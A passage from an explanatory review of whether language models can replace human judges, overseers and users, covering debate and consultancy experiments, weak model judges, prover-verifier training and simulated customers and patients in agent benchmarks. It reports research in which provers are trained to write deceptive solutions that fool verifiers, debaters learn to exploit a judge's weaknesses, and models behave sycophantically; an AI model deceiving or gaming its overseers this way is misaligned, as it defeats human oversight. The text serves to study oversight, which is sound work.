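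Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *TaP*, had GPT-4 write roughly 27,700 questions and tasks in Chinese on university subjects, which often have answers that experts would accept as correct. GPT-4 then compared different models' answers to them. Models trained on this data outperformed models trained on existing open datasets. The new dataset was also much larger than the open preference datasets and had longer answers, so the quality of GPT-4's labels may not be the main reason for the improvement.

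Jin and colleagues checked 300 comparisons and found that GPT-4 agreed with three computer science doctoral students 79% to 89% of the time, while the students agreed with one another 77% to 80% of the time. This is encouraging, but the students were not experts in most of the subjects. The AI annotators mostly agreed with one another more than 90% of the time. A developer who took that as a sign of expert consensus would overestimate how settled the answers are.

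Synthetic labels can also work when the raters' criteria are written down. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark, gave a model and human annotators the same descriptions of what particular users wanted, and the model and annotators preferred the same answer in 97.5% of 2,830 pairs. However, these comparisons were easy, since people gave the better answers an average score of 0.97 out of 1 and the worse ones 0.12.

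*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) tested a model trained on rewards from written specifications. A majority of LLM judges preferred it to the original model in 63.3% of comparisons and preferred the original in 13.3%. For human annotators, the figures were 50.7% and 8.7%. People declared more ties, but when they had a preference, they favoured the trained model about as often as the judges did. The annotators were not experts, and experts might have found faults that both the annotators and the judges missed.

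A developer therefore has to ask some experts before assuming they agree. In the MultiPref dataset described earlier, two screened experts gave different labels to about half the comparisons.

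## Can simulated overseers stand in for human ones?

A developer who trains a model on people's judgments relies on those people to notice its mistakes. Mistakes become difficult to notice once the model knows more than they do. For example, a person may be unable to tell from reading a long program whether it will work, and may reward one that only looks right. Scalable oversight means trying to supervise a system more capable than its supervisor, usually by giving the supervisor help. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists reasons human supervisors make systematic errors, including limited attention, prior beliefs and flawed reasoning.

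Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often replace the human supervisor with a language model that is weaker than the models it supervises. If a developer wants the model to do the supervising, competence leakage helps, because the model should reach the right verdict as often as possible. But it makes the model less useful for predicting how well a person would supervise, since a faithful simulation should be fooled when the person would be.

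### Debate and consultancy

Suppose a judge has to decide whether a new drug interacts dangerously with a common painkiller, but doesn't know the answer. In a debate, researchers assign one copy of a strong model to argue that it does and another to argue that it doesn't. Each copy writes an opening argument, then reads the other's arguments and replies, typically for three rounds in total. The judge reads the exchange, in some versions asking questions, and chooses an answer. Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018, hoping it would favour the truth because refuting a lie should be easier than telling one convincingly.

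In consultancy, the judge questions a single model over several rounds before deciding on an answer. The researchers assign the model an answer to argue for, which is correct half the time. This imitates a bad case of ordinary human feedback, in which one persuasive system faces no opposition. A judge who always believed the model would be right 50% of the time. Studies also record how often judges are right without any help, because a procedure is useful only if it improves on that.

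### Weaker models in place of people

Experiments on debate in 2022 used human judges, and within two years several teams had also tried models in that role. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used only model judges, as "stand-ins for human judges", to save money and time. It compared procedures on nine tasks with 128 questions each, which took about five million model calls. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the debater and consultant, and the judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro itself and three weaker models.

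Judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy on every kind of task. Debate also usually made them more accurate than answering alone when only the debaters could read an article containing the answer. But on text questions where the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate gave two judges little or no advantage over answering alone and made the weakest and strongest judges less accurate.

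Applying these results to people requires assuming that a weaker model errs as a less informed person does. Kenton and colleagues did not test this assumption, and they list the lack of human judges as a limitation. They also suspect that judging debates is unfamiliar to models trained mostly to answer questions directly. If so, a model might misjudge a debate because the task is unfamiliar, while a person who knew just as little might follow the argument easily.

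Other studies offer only indirect support for the assumption. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) connects its use of weaker judges to an earlier finding that strong models agree with human preferences more than 80% of the time. But that finding concerns strong models and ordinary preferences, so it doesn't show that a weak model is misled by the same arguments as a person. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) compared how models and people rated debate speeches. Some models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another, though strong models tended to give lower scores. But these ratings don't show whether a judge would be misled, since a judge can recognize a good speech and still believe the wrong side.

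### Equal accuracy, different answers

A better test gives people and models the same judging task. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 Americans, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged whether claims about the disease, such as how well cloth masks work, were true in 448 debates and 448 consultancies. GPT-4o argued in both and also served as the simulated judge, with and without a persona based on a real judge's demographics and beliefs about COVID-19.

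| Judge | Accuracy after debate | Agreement with the human judge |
|---|---|---|
| People | 70.1% | – |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 69.8% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4o with a persona | 78.5% | 66.1% |

Without a persona, GPT-4o was right almost exactly as often as people were, but its answers differed from theirs in about a third of cases. Equally accurate judges can disagree because they can be wrong about different claims. Two judges who are each right 70% of the time would agree 58% of the time if their errors were unrelated (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). GPT-4o agreed with people more often than that, so it shared some of their errors, perhaps because the same claims were hard for both.

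The persona raised accuracy by almost 9 points without improving agreement. In the most accurate version, the debaters knew the judge's persona and could adapt to it, but accuracy was 77.3% even when they did not know it. Rahman and colleagues' suggestion that such judges could help to supervise advanced models is a claim about competence. The simulation predicted the real judges less well than the correct answers alone would have, since a judge that was always right would have agreed with people 70.1% of the time.

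In consultancy, the persona did help, raising agreement with the human judges from 52.2% to 64.7%. But a breakdown of the sessions by the consultant's position implies that the human judges ended up accepting the consultant's answer about 73% of the time. A simulated judge that always believed the consultant would therefore have agreed with them more often than the persona did, although it would have been right in only about half of the sessions.

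### The effect of a debate on people and models

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, analysed 507 decisions by people and more than 75,000 by models on questions about ten scientific and technological developments. For example, a participant first stated a general belief about whether anyone had built aircraft that fly faster than sound, then chose between two statements about American policy on supersonic flight in the 1970s. Roughly half the participants held true general beliefs and half held false ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for both statements in a debate, or for one of them in a consultancy, and the participant chose again.

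Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Of the 54 people who started with the wrong answer, 19 switched to the right one, while only 4 of the 38 who started with the right answer switched to the wrong one. Consultancy left accuracy about the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after), though people became much more confident. The 9-point difference in final accuracy between debate and consultancy could be due to chance, because the groups had only 92 and 80 people.

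When the models had no assigned beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of statistical significance. Accuracy for the three other proprietary models changed by 3 points or less. These models already answered most questions correctly without debate, so debate had much less room to raise their accuracy than people's, and more room to lower it.

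Claude's high starting accuracy could by itself explain much of its decline. Among people, 35% of those who were wrong switched to the right answer, and 11% of those who were right switched to the wrong one. If a group that started at 85.3% switched at the same rates, its accuracy would fall to about 81.5%, because it would start with far more right answers than wrong ones. Real people who started at 85% would probably know more and be harder to mislead. Claude lost right answers at the same rate as people but corrected only 5 of its 28 wrong ones, or 18%. With so few wrong answers, this difference could be due to chance.

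Carro and colleagues therefore also prompted the models with true or false general beliefs, which lowered their average starting accuracy to between 50% and 54%. The table separates the judges by belief. The last column gives the share of initially wrong answers that judges with a false belief corrected after the debate.

| Judge | False belief, before | False belief, after | True belief, before | True belief, after | Wrong answers corrected (false belief) |
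|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20.0% | 44.4% | 61.7% | 70.2% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 17.7% | 26.8% | 89.9% | 94.9% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.5% | 20.2% | 97.0% | 100% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.1% | 8.1% | 91.4% | 93.4% | 8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.1% | 7.6% | 99.0% | 100% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.7% | 5.6% | 86.4% | 99.5% | 4% |

After the debate, people with true beliefs were 26 points more accurate than people with false ones. For the models, the gap was 68 to 94 points, or 2.6 to 3.6 times as large. Each human group had fewer than 50 people, so the real gap could plausibly be from 6 to 45 points, but even 45 is well below the models' smallest gap. Debate also narrowed the gap for people, from 42 points to 26, but widened it for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2.

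Assigning beliefs makes the averages comparable, but it requires the model to ignore what it has learned that contradicts them. A person who thinks that supersonic aircraft never existed has probably never heard of Concorde, whereas the model has. The prompt also included an instruction to change its view if the debate gave strong enough reasons, and Carro and colleagues acknowledge that these instructions may conflict. A model that kept its false belief may only have been following the instruction to hold it. The results are therefore better evidence against this way of simulating mistaken people than against simulating them at all.

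Three small open models made errors that ignorance alone can't explain. With no assigned belief, Llama 3.1 8B was right 83% of the time when the argument for the correct statement came first, but only 42% when it came second. For Gemma 3 4B, the figures were 68% and 27%. Someone who knew nothing about the subject might be right half the time, but wouldn't necessarily favour whichever side came first.

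### Conclusions that simulated judges would have got wrong

If a developer had run these experiments only on Claude Sonnet 4 without assigned beliefs, debate would have looked harmful. When the model was assigned beliefs, debate would have looked worse than consultancy at correcting false ones. Accuracy among simulated judges with false beliefs rose from 11% to 21% after consultancy and fell from 13% to 8% after debate. Among people with false beliefs, accuracy instead rose from 20% to 44% after debate and fell from 38% to 34% after consultancy, although these groups were small. A developer who used GPT-5.2 without assigned beliefs would have correctly concluded that debate helps, but would have measured a benefit only about a third as large as the benefit to people.

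The developer might also have discarded people's confidence after a debate, which helped to show whether they were right. Counting only answers given with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 raised their accuracy from 61% to 74%. But the copies of Claude that judged in panels with assigned false beliefs were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones.

Panels of judges would also have seemed less worthwhile if the study had used only simulated judges. When Carro and colleagues sorted people into groups of three and took a majority vote, debate raised the groups' accuracy from 43% to 63%. For panels of three copies of Claude, accuracy rose from 51% to 54%, which was not a significant increase. Copies of one model that share an assigned belief tend to make the same mistakes, which a majority vote can't correct.

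Simulated judges can lead to the right conclusion. In the COVID-19 study, debate beat consultancy with human judges and with every kind of simulated judge, so a developer who only wanted to rank the two procedures would have ranked them correctly. The debaters had reference sources to cite, which fits a suggestion by Carro and colleagues that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when the judge has to give up an existing belief. Simulated judges may be more reliable when the procedure being tested mainly passes on information, though two studies aren't enough to establish this.

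### How people change their minds

A faithful simulated judge has to start with the beliefs a person would have and respond to arguments as that person would. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested these two abilities separately. They asked 391 people in Britain for their views on universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. The participants rated their agreement with a statement on a five-point scale, read three Reddit comments and rated their agreement again. Six models then simulated each participant using a persona based on that person's demographics, personality and familiarity with each topic.

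When the models also received people's real starting views, five of the six showed no significant overall bias in predicting their final views, partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The average error for an individual ranged from 0.64 to 0.90 points across models. The models predicted small changes too often, and too rarely predicted no change or a large one. Most also gave too many neutral answers. When the models had to guess the starting views from the personas, none reproduced the starting or final views.

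The models were no better than chance at predicting which comments a person would find convincing. People disagreed with one another about the comments, so perhaps nothing could have predicted an individual's ranking well. But the models ranked the comments much the same way whichever persona they were given. A panel of simulated judges might therefore agree about which debater was more convincing when real judges would be divided.

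This seems to conflict with the debate experiments, in which models with false beliefs rarely changed their answers. One explanation is that a small change of view shows up on a five-point scale but often doesn't change a choice between two statements. When Gemini 3 Flash had a false belief, for example, its answers hardly changed after the debates, but its average confidence fell from 96 to 87.

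When simulating oversight, it helps to collect people's real starting beliefs. In tests with three of the models, removing demographics and personality from the persona made no consistent difference. Starting beliefs were much more informative, and asking a human judge one question before a debate takes little effort compared with having that person judge it. But starting beliefs alone aren't enough, because the models still responded to the comments differently from people.

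Human supervisors also have beliefs about the system they supervise. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had 192 people answer questions about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban with help from a chatbot. They knew the chatbot was usually but not always right. Its direct answers were correct for three of each person's four questions. With its help, their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have reached 75% by accepting all its direct answers.

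Half of the participants first read arguments for both possible answers. This didn't help overall, but it made people more accurate on the questions the chatbot had got wrong, a comparison the researchers had not planned. In a second study, people researched a model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

Real supervisors will usually expect the system to be right, because they know it performs well most of the time. Judges in debates with assigned sides have no such reason to favor one side. A simulated judge that evaluates arguments without this expectation could notice a rare mistake more quickly than a real supervisor would.

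People can also know things that a model doesn't. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a chatbot outperformed both the chatbot alone and people alone. They concluded that people's own knowledge probably contributed, and that this advantage will shrink as models improve. A weaker model that learned from much the same text as the stronger one may have little to add, so an experiment that uses it in place of people could underestimate how much people contribute today.

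The researchers also tried to reuse the participants' ways of questioning the chatbot. For each of 72 new questions, they showed GPT-3.5 a participant's conversation on the same topic and told it to imitate that person's strategy. No participant's conversations raised accuracy from 75% to the target of 85%, although one person's came within a fraction of a point. The experiment tested whether the strategies were useful, but not whether GPT-3.5 made mistakes on the same questions as the person it imitated.

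### Text that a small model can check

The most encouraging evidence for using small models in place of people comes from work on making answers easier to check. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trained two models on school maths problems. A larger model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a smaller one, the verifier, estimated whether each was correct. In every round, the researchers trained the verifier on solutions from earlier rounds, then trained the prover in two roles. The prover earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier when its role was helpful, and for incorrect solutions that did so when its role was sneaky.

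As training went on, people with limited time judged the helpful solutions more accurately and the sneaky ones less accurately. Solutions that were easier for the small model to check were also easier for people, and more deceptive solutions fooled both. Kirchner and colleagues found this surprising because the training had used no human judgments of the solutions.

The small verifier predicted whether checking would become easier or harder for people, which is a weaker result than predicting their verdicts, because two judges' accuracy can fall together even if they miss errors in different solutions. School maths is also a favourable case, because a careful reader can find a wrong step from the text alone. A patient reading a debate about a drug often can't check the claims that matter.

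This training also made the prover less accurate. It solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only to give correct answers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) avoided this loss by dividing the work between two models. One solves the problem, and the other rewrites the solution so that a small verifier can check it. The rewritten solutions were correct 56.9% of the time, almost the same as the originals (57.0%), while a single prover trained in the older way reached 22.3%. Kim and Lee did not have people check the rewritten solutions. The earlier human results may not apply to these solutions, since the new method trains a different model for a different task.

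### What would an expert overseer add?

The human judges in both debate studies were lay people, and experts seldom take part in such experiments. In a common design called sandwiching, a non-expert supervises a model and an expert then checks the result. Researchers usually choose questions with known answers, so an answer key can replace the expert. The answer key works for measuring competence, but it leaves no record of how experts judge a debate.

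An expert might notice an important point that neither debater raised, such as a patient's kidney disease in a debate about a drug. Experts would also start with more correct answers, so a debate would have less to correct. But experts may disagree with one another. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that current oversight procedures divide a hard task into parts and assume that one person can judge each part correctly. In AI safety research, one part might be deciding how relevant an experiment is to whether a model is scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals). A single simulated expert would hide any disagreement about that, and a panel of personas might too, since the simulated forecasters described earlier were nearly unanimous.

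None of these studies compares a simulated expert overseer with real ones. Carro and colleagues did steer three small models toward personas they expected to hold true beliefs, mostly scientists and engineers, such as a physicist and an astronomer. Before the debates, none of the models was more accurate with this steering, and Gemma 3 4B was about 11 points less accurate. The human judges included no experts for comparison.

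*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) collected 117 rankings from 20 experts, who had completed or were working toward PhDs, to check how well a model judge captured their taste. They ranked AI agents' attempts to reproduce published results, using their own sense of what makes a replication faithful. Rankings like these could show whether a simulated expert values the same work as real experts, but not whether the same misleading argument would persuade both, because nobody was arguing for either side.

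To test whether a model simulates expert overseers as faithfully as lay ones, researchers could have physicians and patients judge the same medical debates, then simulate both groups with one model. For each group, they would need to compare how often the real and simulated judges corrected a wrong answer and how often they abandoned a right one. If they compared only final accuracy, a simulated physician could look faithful just because the model can answer the medical questions correctly.

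### When the model is the overseer

A developer who wants the model itself to supervise can ignore many of these mismatches. Without assigned beliefs, the five proprietary models were right 79% to 96% of the time after Carro and colleagues' debates, compared with 58% for people. On those questions, any of them would have been a better judge than a typical participant, and giving it a person's false beliefs would only have made it less accurate. But the models owed much of this accuracy to facts they already knew, and an overseer of a stronger system will often have to judge claims it can't check from memory.

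High average accuracy is also not enough if the overseer's verdicts serve as preference labels, because training then rewards whatever persuades the overseer. Kenton and colleagues examined cases in which the consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. Judges found it about as convincing when it was wrong as when it was right, so training on their verdicts could reinforce its mistakes. When a second model argued against the first, judges were much better at spotting wrong answers, though somewhat worse at accepting right ones.

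Training can also teach debaters to exploit a particular judge's weaknesses. Carro and colleagues cite a project in which debaters trained with a weaker model as judge learned to do this, although the training also improved accuracy on maths problems. Developers can correct for a known weakness, such as a preference for the first argument, by showing each debate in both orders, but they may not know about others until a debater finds them. People may have different weaknesses from a model judge, so a debater that has learned to fool the model won't necessarily fool a person, and one that no longer fools the model might still fool the people who check the model's verdicts.

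## Do evaluations with simulated users predict results with real people?

A medical chatbot that can give the right answer can still fail the person using it, who has to describe the problem, understand the reply and decide what to do. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,298 people in Britain in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the right level of care for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Participants imagined themselves in the scenario, chose a level of care and named the medical conditions they had considered. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly search engines and health websites.

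People who used the chatbots were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care, and worse at naming relevant conditions. The researchers then replaced the people with GPT-4o, told it that it was a patient with no medical knowledge, and had it consult the same three models ten times about each scenario.

| | Models given the whole scenario | Simulated patients using the models | Real people using the models |
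|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | 60.7% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right level of care | 56.3% | 57.3% | under 44.2% |

The simulated patients chose the right level of care about as often as the models did alone. Accuracy in identifying conditions was 34 points lower with a simulated patient than with the models alone, and at least 60 points lower with a real person.

The simulation also poorly predicted which scenarios people would find hard. When simulated patients were 10 points more accurate on one scenario than on another, real people were only 2 to 3 points more accurate at choosing the level of care, and no more accurate at naming conditions. The small difference for level of care is partly due to the simulation's extreme scores. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or all ten chose a wrong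 one. Even if such a simulation ranked the scenarios perfectly, a 10-point difference in its scores would correspond to a smaller difference among people. The extreme scores don't explain the lack of a relationship for naming conditions, although ten scenarios are too few to rule out a moderate one. The human data date from late 2024, and newer models might simulate patients better.

### Customers in agent benchmarks

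Developers also use simulated people to test agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. In τ-bench, a widely used benchmark, the agent works in customer service and a language model plays the customer. A program then mainly checks whether the agent made the right changes to a database of orders or bookings. Two teams have replaced the simulated customer with real people.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first changed only the model that played the customer. The same GPT-4o agent completed 67.0% of the retail tasks when the customer was Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 75.9% when it was Claude Sonnet 4.5. If two developers tested their agents with different simulated customers, a 9-point gap could easily make the worse agent look better.

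The researchers then gave people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria 18 of the tasks, chosen by how often the agent had completed them in five runs with a simulated customer. With American participants, the agent completed 31% of the tasks it had never completed in simulation, but only 39% of those it had completed three times out of five. Across all levels of difficulty, the simulated and real success rates differed by an average of 15.1 percentage points. Some of this difference is noise, because an agent that completes a task 20% of the time has a one-in-three chance of failing it five times in a row.

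The simulated customer had no particular dialect or nationality, so the same simulated results were compared with those of every group. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the average difference between simulated and real results was 13.0 points for speakers of Standard American English, 15.6 for Kenyans, 17.6 for Nigerians, and 18.9 for both Indians and speakers of African American English. With about 40 people in each group, chance alone would produce a difference of around 5 points even if the simulation were perfect, so the order of the last few groups means little. But across all ages, the agent completed only 39.4% of tasks for speakers of African American English, compared with 50.6% for speakers of Standard American English, a gap that testing with one generic simulated customer would not reveal.

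Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 simulators with 451 Americans on 165 retail and airline tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models, by as much as 14 points. These models gave more information at the start than people did and were less likely to accuse the agent of performing badly. In one task, a participant who wanted to return an air purifier gave only a name and postcode when the agent asked for details, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o, simulating the user in the same task, answered in polite, complete sentences and finished in three turns.

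The simulated customers also generally gave the agent higher ratings afterwards than people did. GPT-5.1 rated it higher on human-likeness, by 55% of the length of the scale, and on overall performance, by 18%, but was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task.

A simulator that makes an agent look worse isn't necessarily more realistic. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes user models, trained on real conversations, that substantially lowered assistants' apparent performance, and credits these models with exposing hidden weaknesses. Zhou, Sun and colleagues tested four models trained to imitate users or human behaviour, and an agent did worse with all four than with people. But these models were often bad at playing the customer, and one sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent.

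Prompting did not fix the problem either. Zhou, Sun and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but expressed uncertainty twice as often as people did. On the 50 tasks tested, the average difference between real and simulated success rates grew from 18 to 29 points.

### Customers who lose interest

The people in both studies were playing customers with an assigned goal, so they had little reason to give up. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used sales conversations between an AI agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. At several points in each conversation, a model generated the customer's next message from the conversation so far. Among customers who never bought anything, 25.1% of the real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated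 ones. Among customers who did buy, the real and simulated messages showed almost the same level of interest.

Chen then told the simulator that it could be uninterested or impatient. This cut its average error to about a fifth of what it had been, but it now showed too little interest for the eventual buyers. Chen concludes that prompting can't solve the problem, but that is too strong. Nobody had told the simulator who would buy, so even a perfect one would seem somewhat too interested for people who didn't buy and not interested enough for those who did. The original simulator's clearer fault was that it was too interested on average, and the instruction largely corrected that.

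### When simulated users push back

Simulated users sometimes push back more than real users do. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, studied 1,777 real chatbot conversations in which the assistant had challenged or endorsed a claim the user had made. Real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. When the model GPT-6 Luna wrote the user's reply instead, it pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. The table shows the results when a language model also judged whether the assistant's position was correct.

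| The assistant | Real users pushing back | GPT-6 Luna pushing back |
|---|---|---|
| Challenged the user and was right | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| Challenged the user and was wrong | 23.8% | 48.8% |
| Endorsed the user's claim and was right | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| Endorsed the user's claim and was wrong | 12.2% | 58.1% |

Real users reacted mostly to whether the assistant agreed with them, while Luna reacted mostly to whether it was right. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed with part of the argument. The real user then repeated the argument, but Luna, simulating that user, explained why it was wrong. This looks like competence leakage, as with the simulated pupils described earlier.

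The difference matters in tests of sycophancy, which check whether a model gives up a correct answer when a user objects. A simulated user who objects mainly to wrong answers rarely tests this, so a sycophantic model could pass.

The size of Huang's main result depends on what counts as pushback. Luna often answered a challenge by saying that the assistant had misunderstood its request, and in about half of the sampled replies of this kind, it was insisting on the original point. If half of all such replies count as pushback, the difference between Luna and real users in the effect of a challenge shrinks from 12 points to 5. Language models also did all the labelling. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 responded to challenges and endorsements more like real users than Luna did, but pushed back much too often overall.

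The users in Huang's study were defending an opinion, whereas a customer returning a purifier just wants to finish a task. That difference may explain why this result seems to contradict the finding that simulated customers push back too little. Developers can't assume that a simulator that is too compliant in one setting will be so in another.

### How a clear patient hides a chatbot's weakness

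Suppose a man has a terrible headache, a stiff neck and eyes that hurt in bright light. The headache reached its worst within seconds, which suggests bleeding around the brain. A simulated patient receives these facts in its prompt and writes that it suddenly got the worst headache of its life, its neck is stiff and light hurts. The chatbot tells it to call an ambulance. A real person instead writes that they've had a bad headache since last night and asks what to take for it. The chatbot suggests a painkiller and a dark room.

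Suppose chatbot A gives the right advice 95% of the time when patients mention that their headache started suddenly and 40% of the time when they don't. Chatbot B always asks how the headache began and is right 90% of the time either way. If every simulated patient mentions the sudden start, A scores 95% and B scores 90%. If only half of real patients mention it, A is right 67.5% of the time and B 90%. Choosing a chatbot by its evaluation score would therefore mean choosing the worse one, because the simulated patients volunteer the information that B is better at getting.

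Similarly, in Bean and colleagues' study, two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one said that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, the participant's first message left out important information.

Participants also often failed to include the chatbots' relevant suggestions in their answers. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, but participants named one in less than 35% of their answers. On average, a chatbot suggested about two conditions per conversation. Of these, 34% were relevant, compared with 39% of the conditions participants named, so participants were little better than chance at picking out the right suggestions. A simulated patient with GPT-4o's medical knowledge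 can probably recognize the right suggestion, even if its prompt says it has none.

Simulated patients can also hide a weakness in the agent being tested by being too similar to one another. *The Average Patient* (2026) compared 17 models with people who had completed mental health questionnaires. When the prompt specified only the severity of depression, almost all the simulated patients had every symptom in an interview, while many real people with the same total score lacked at least one. On such simulated patients, an agent that carefully assesses symptoms scores no better than one that always reports every symptom as present.

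When the simulated patients had real people's symptom profiles, the careful agent got 96% to 98% of the symptoms right, while always reporting every symptom would have been right only 81% of the time. The profiles also restored half to two-thirds of the variation between patients.

### What simulated users are good for

Unlike with real people, a developer can test two agents on the same simulated customer, or rerun a conversation after changing one instruction, thousands of times. Zhou, Sun and colleagues still recommend simulators for quick experiments and broad comparisons, but with a human check before any claim about real users.

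Simulators can rank systems to some extent. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether six simulators could reproduce a ranking of nine agents that helped people create things such as apps and documents. The real ranking came from users' reactions in about 1,000 sessions per agent. The best simulator's ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.67 with the real one, so it put 30 of the 36 pairs of agents in the right order. A simulator based on the newer Claude Sonnet 5 got 26 pairs right, and guessing would get about 18. Such rankings are useful for discarding weak agents, but less useful for choosing between two good ones.

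Success rates with real and simulated users can also be similar when the user has little to contribute. In *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (2026), a robot's control system asked a user to clarify which object to fetch. It succeeded in 27 of 50 tasks with a real person and 29 of 50 with Gemini, although the person's replies averaged 4 words and Gemini's 30. Fifty tasks are too few to rule out a difference of 10 percentage points or more. Still, a short answer is often enough to identify an object, whereas describing an illness takes more detail.

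A simulation can also expose failures cheaply. If a chatbot misses an emergency even when the patient describes it perfectly, it will probably miss it with real patients too. But some failures come from the simulation itself, since the American participants succeeded at tasks that had always failed with a simulated customer. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the agent alone for 49% of those with simulated customers and 24% of those with people. A developer who relied on the simulation might spend too much time fixing the agent's mistakes and too little on helping people who misunderstand or leave things out.

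### Realistic patients and accurate predictions

Researchers often justify using simulated patients by asking doctors whether they seem real. For *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), a benchmark of models acting as general practitioners, two senior physicians read conversations with simulated patients and judged that a real patient could plausibly have said 93.8% of the patients' messages. This check is useful because it can catch simulated patients who speak like textbooks or contradict their own medical records.

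But the physicians were judging whether a patient might send a message, not how often patients would. If half of real patients forget to mention that a headache started suddenly, a simulation in which everyone mentions it could still contain only plausible messages. A physician reading one conversation at a time can't notice that the forgetful patients are missing. Physicians can also question most of the patients they meet, so they may not know what people leave out when typing to a chatbot alone.

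Physicians can sometimes recognize this kind of realism when they compare two simulations. In *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), three physicians compared two versions of a simulated patient in 41 scenarios. In 46% of scenarios they preferred the version that described symptoms more vaguely, and in 24% they preferred the more precise original. But their judgments agreed little more than chance would predict, and the comparison doesn't show how vague a simulated patient should be.

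Simulated users may be validated against people who don't behave like real users. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Triage Like Clinicians?*, chose GPT-4o as their simulated patient because it came closest to three physicians who were playing patients. Physicians know which symptoms matter, so they may play unusually informative patients. The tested models improved in much the same way over a conversation when DeepSeek played the patient instead, so the result is less likely to depend on one simulator, but both simulators could share the same fault.

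Automated measures of realism have similar limits. The simulator in *MIMESIS* (2026) scored 94.0 out of 100 for behaving like real users, 13 points above the best alternative. In Zhou, Hsu and colleagues' comparison, the same simulator came last of six at reproducing the ranking of agents. They also sabotaged a simulator in ten ways to test whether existing measures would detect the faults. Three published sets of measures all missed a simulated user told to favour one agent, and their combined scores rose when simulated users were told to approve broken work. The researchers' own measures caught all ten faults, but the researchers had chosen both the faults and the measures.

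### Novices and experts in safety evaluations

Some safety evaluations ask how much a system helps a person do something, such as recognize an emergency or carry out a dangerous task. Simulated novices must then perform like real ones both with and without the system. Suppose 10% of real novices complete a task alone and 30% with the system's help, a gain of 20 points. If competence leakage lets 60% of simulated novices succeed alone and 70% with help, the simulation overstates how many novices succeed but halves the apparent gain. Bean and colleagues had a human control group but didn't simulate patients working without a chatbot, so their study can't show whether a simulation would get this gain right.

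The evaluators would also have to compare what real and simulated novices tell the system, which wrong answers they accept and what they finally do. They should do this separately for each task and each system, because a simulation that works for one system may fail for another. For instance, if a chatbot asks good questions, it matters less whether simulated patients volunteer information as real patients would, and more whether they answer questions as real patients would.

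For expert users, evaluators would have to check whether simulated experts overlook the same errors and reject the same correct advice as real ones. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which physicians with a model's help did only slightly better at diagnosis than physicians without it, and worse than the model alone. A simulated physician who simply accepted the model's answers would do as well as the model alone, so it would not reproduce this result.

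None of the comparisons of real and simulated users described here separates experts from lay people. Liu and colleagues report a gap between the two groups that could serve as a test. When people had to choose the right hospital department from a written conversation with a patient, doctors were right 87% of the time and lay people 55%. If a model playing both groups were right 85% of the time in each role, its simulated doctors would look faithful, but it would reproduce none of the 32-point gap. Evaluators would then have to repeat the comparison with the system's help, because it may help experts and lay people by different amounts.

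## How many human answers does a usable simulation still need?

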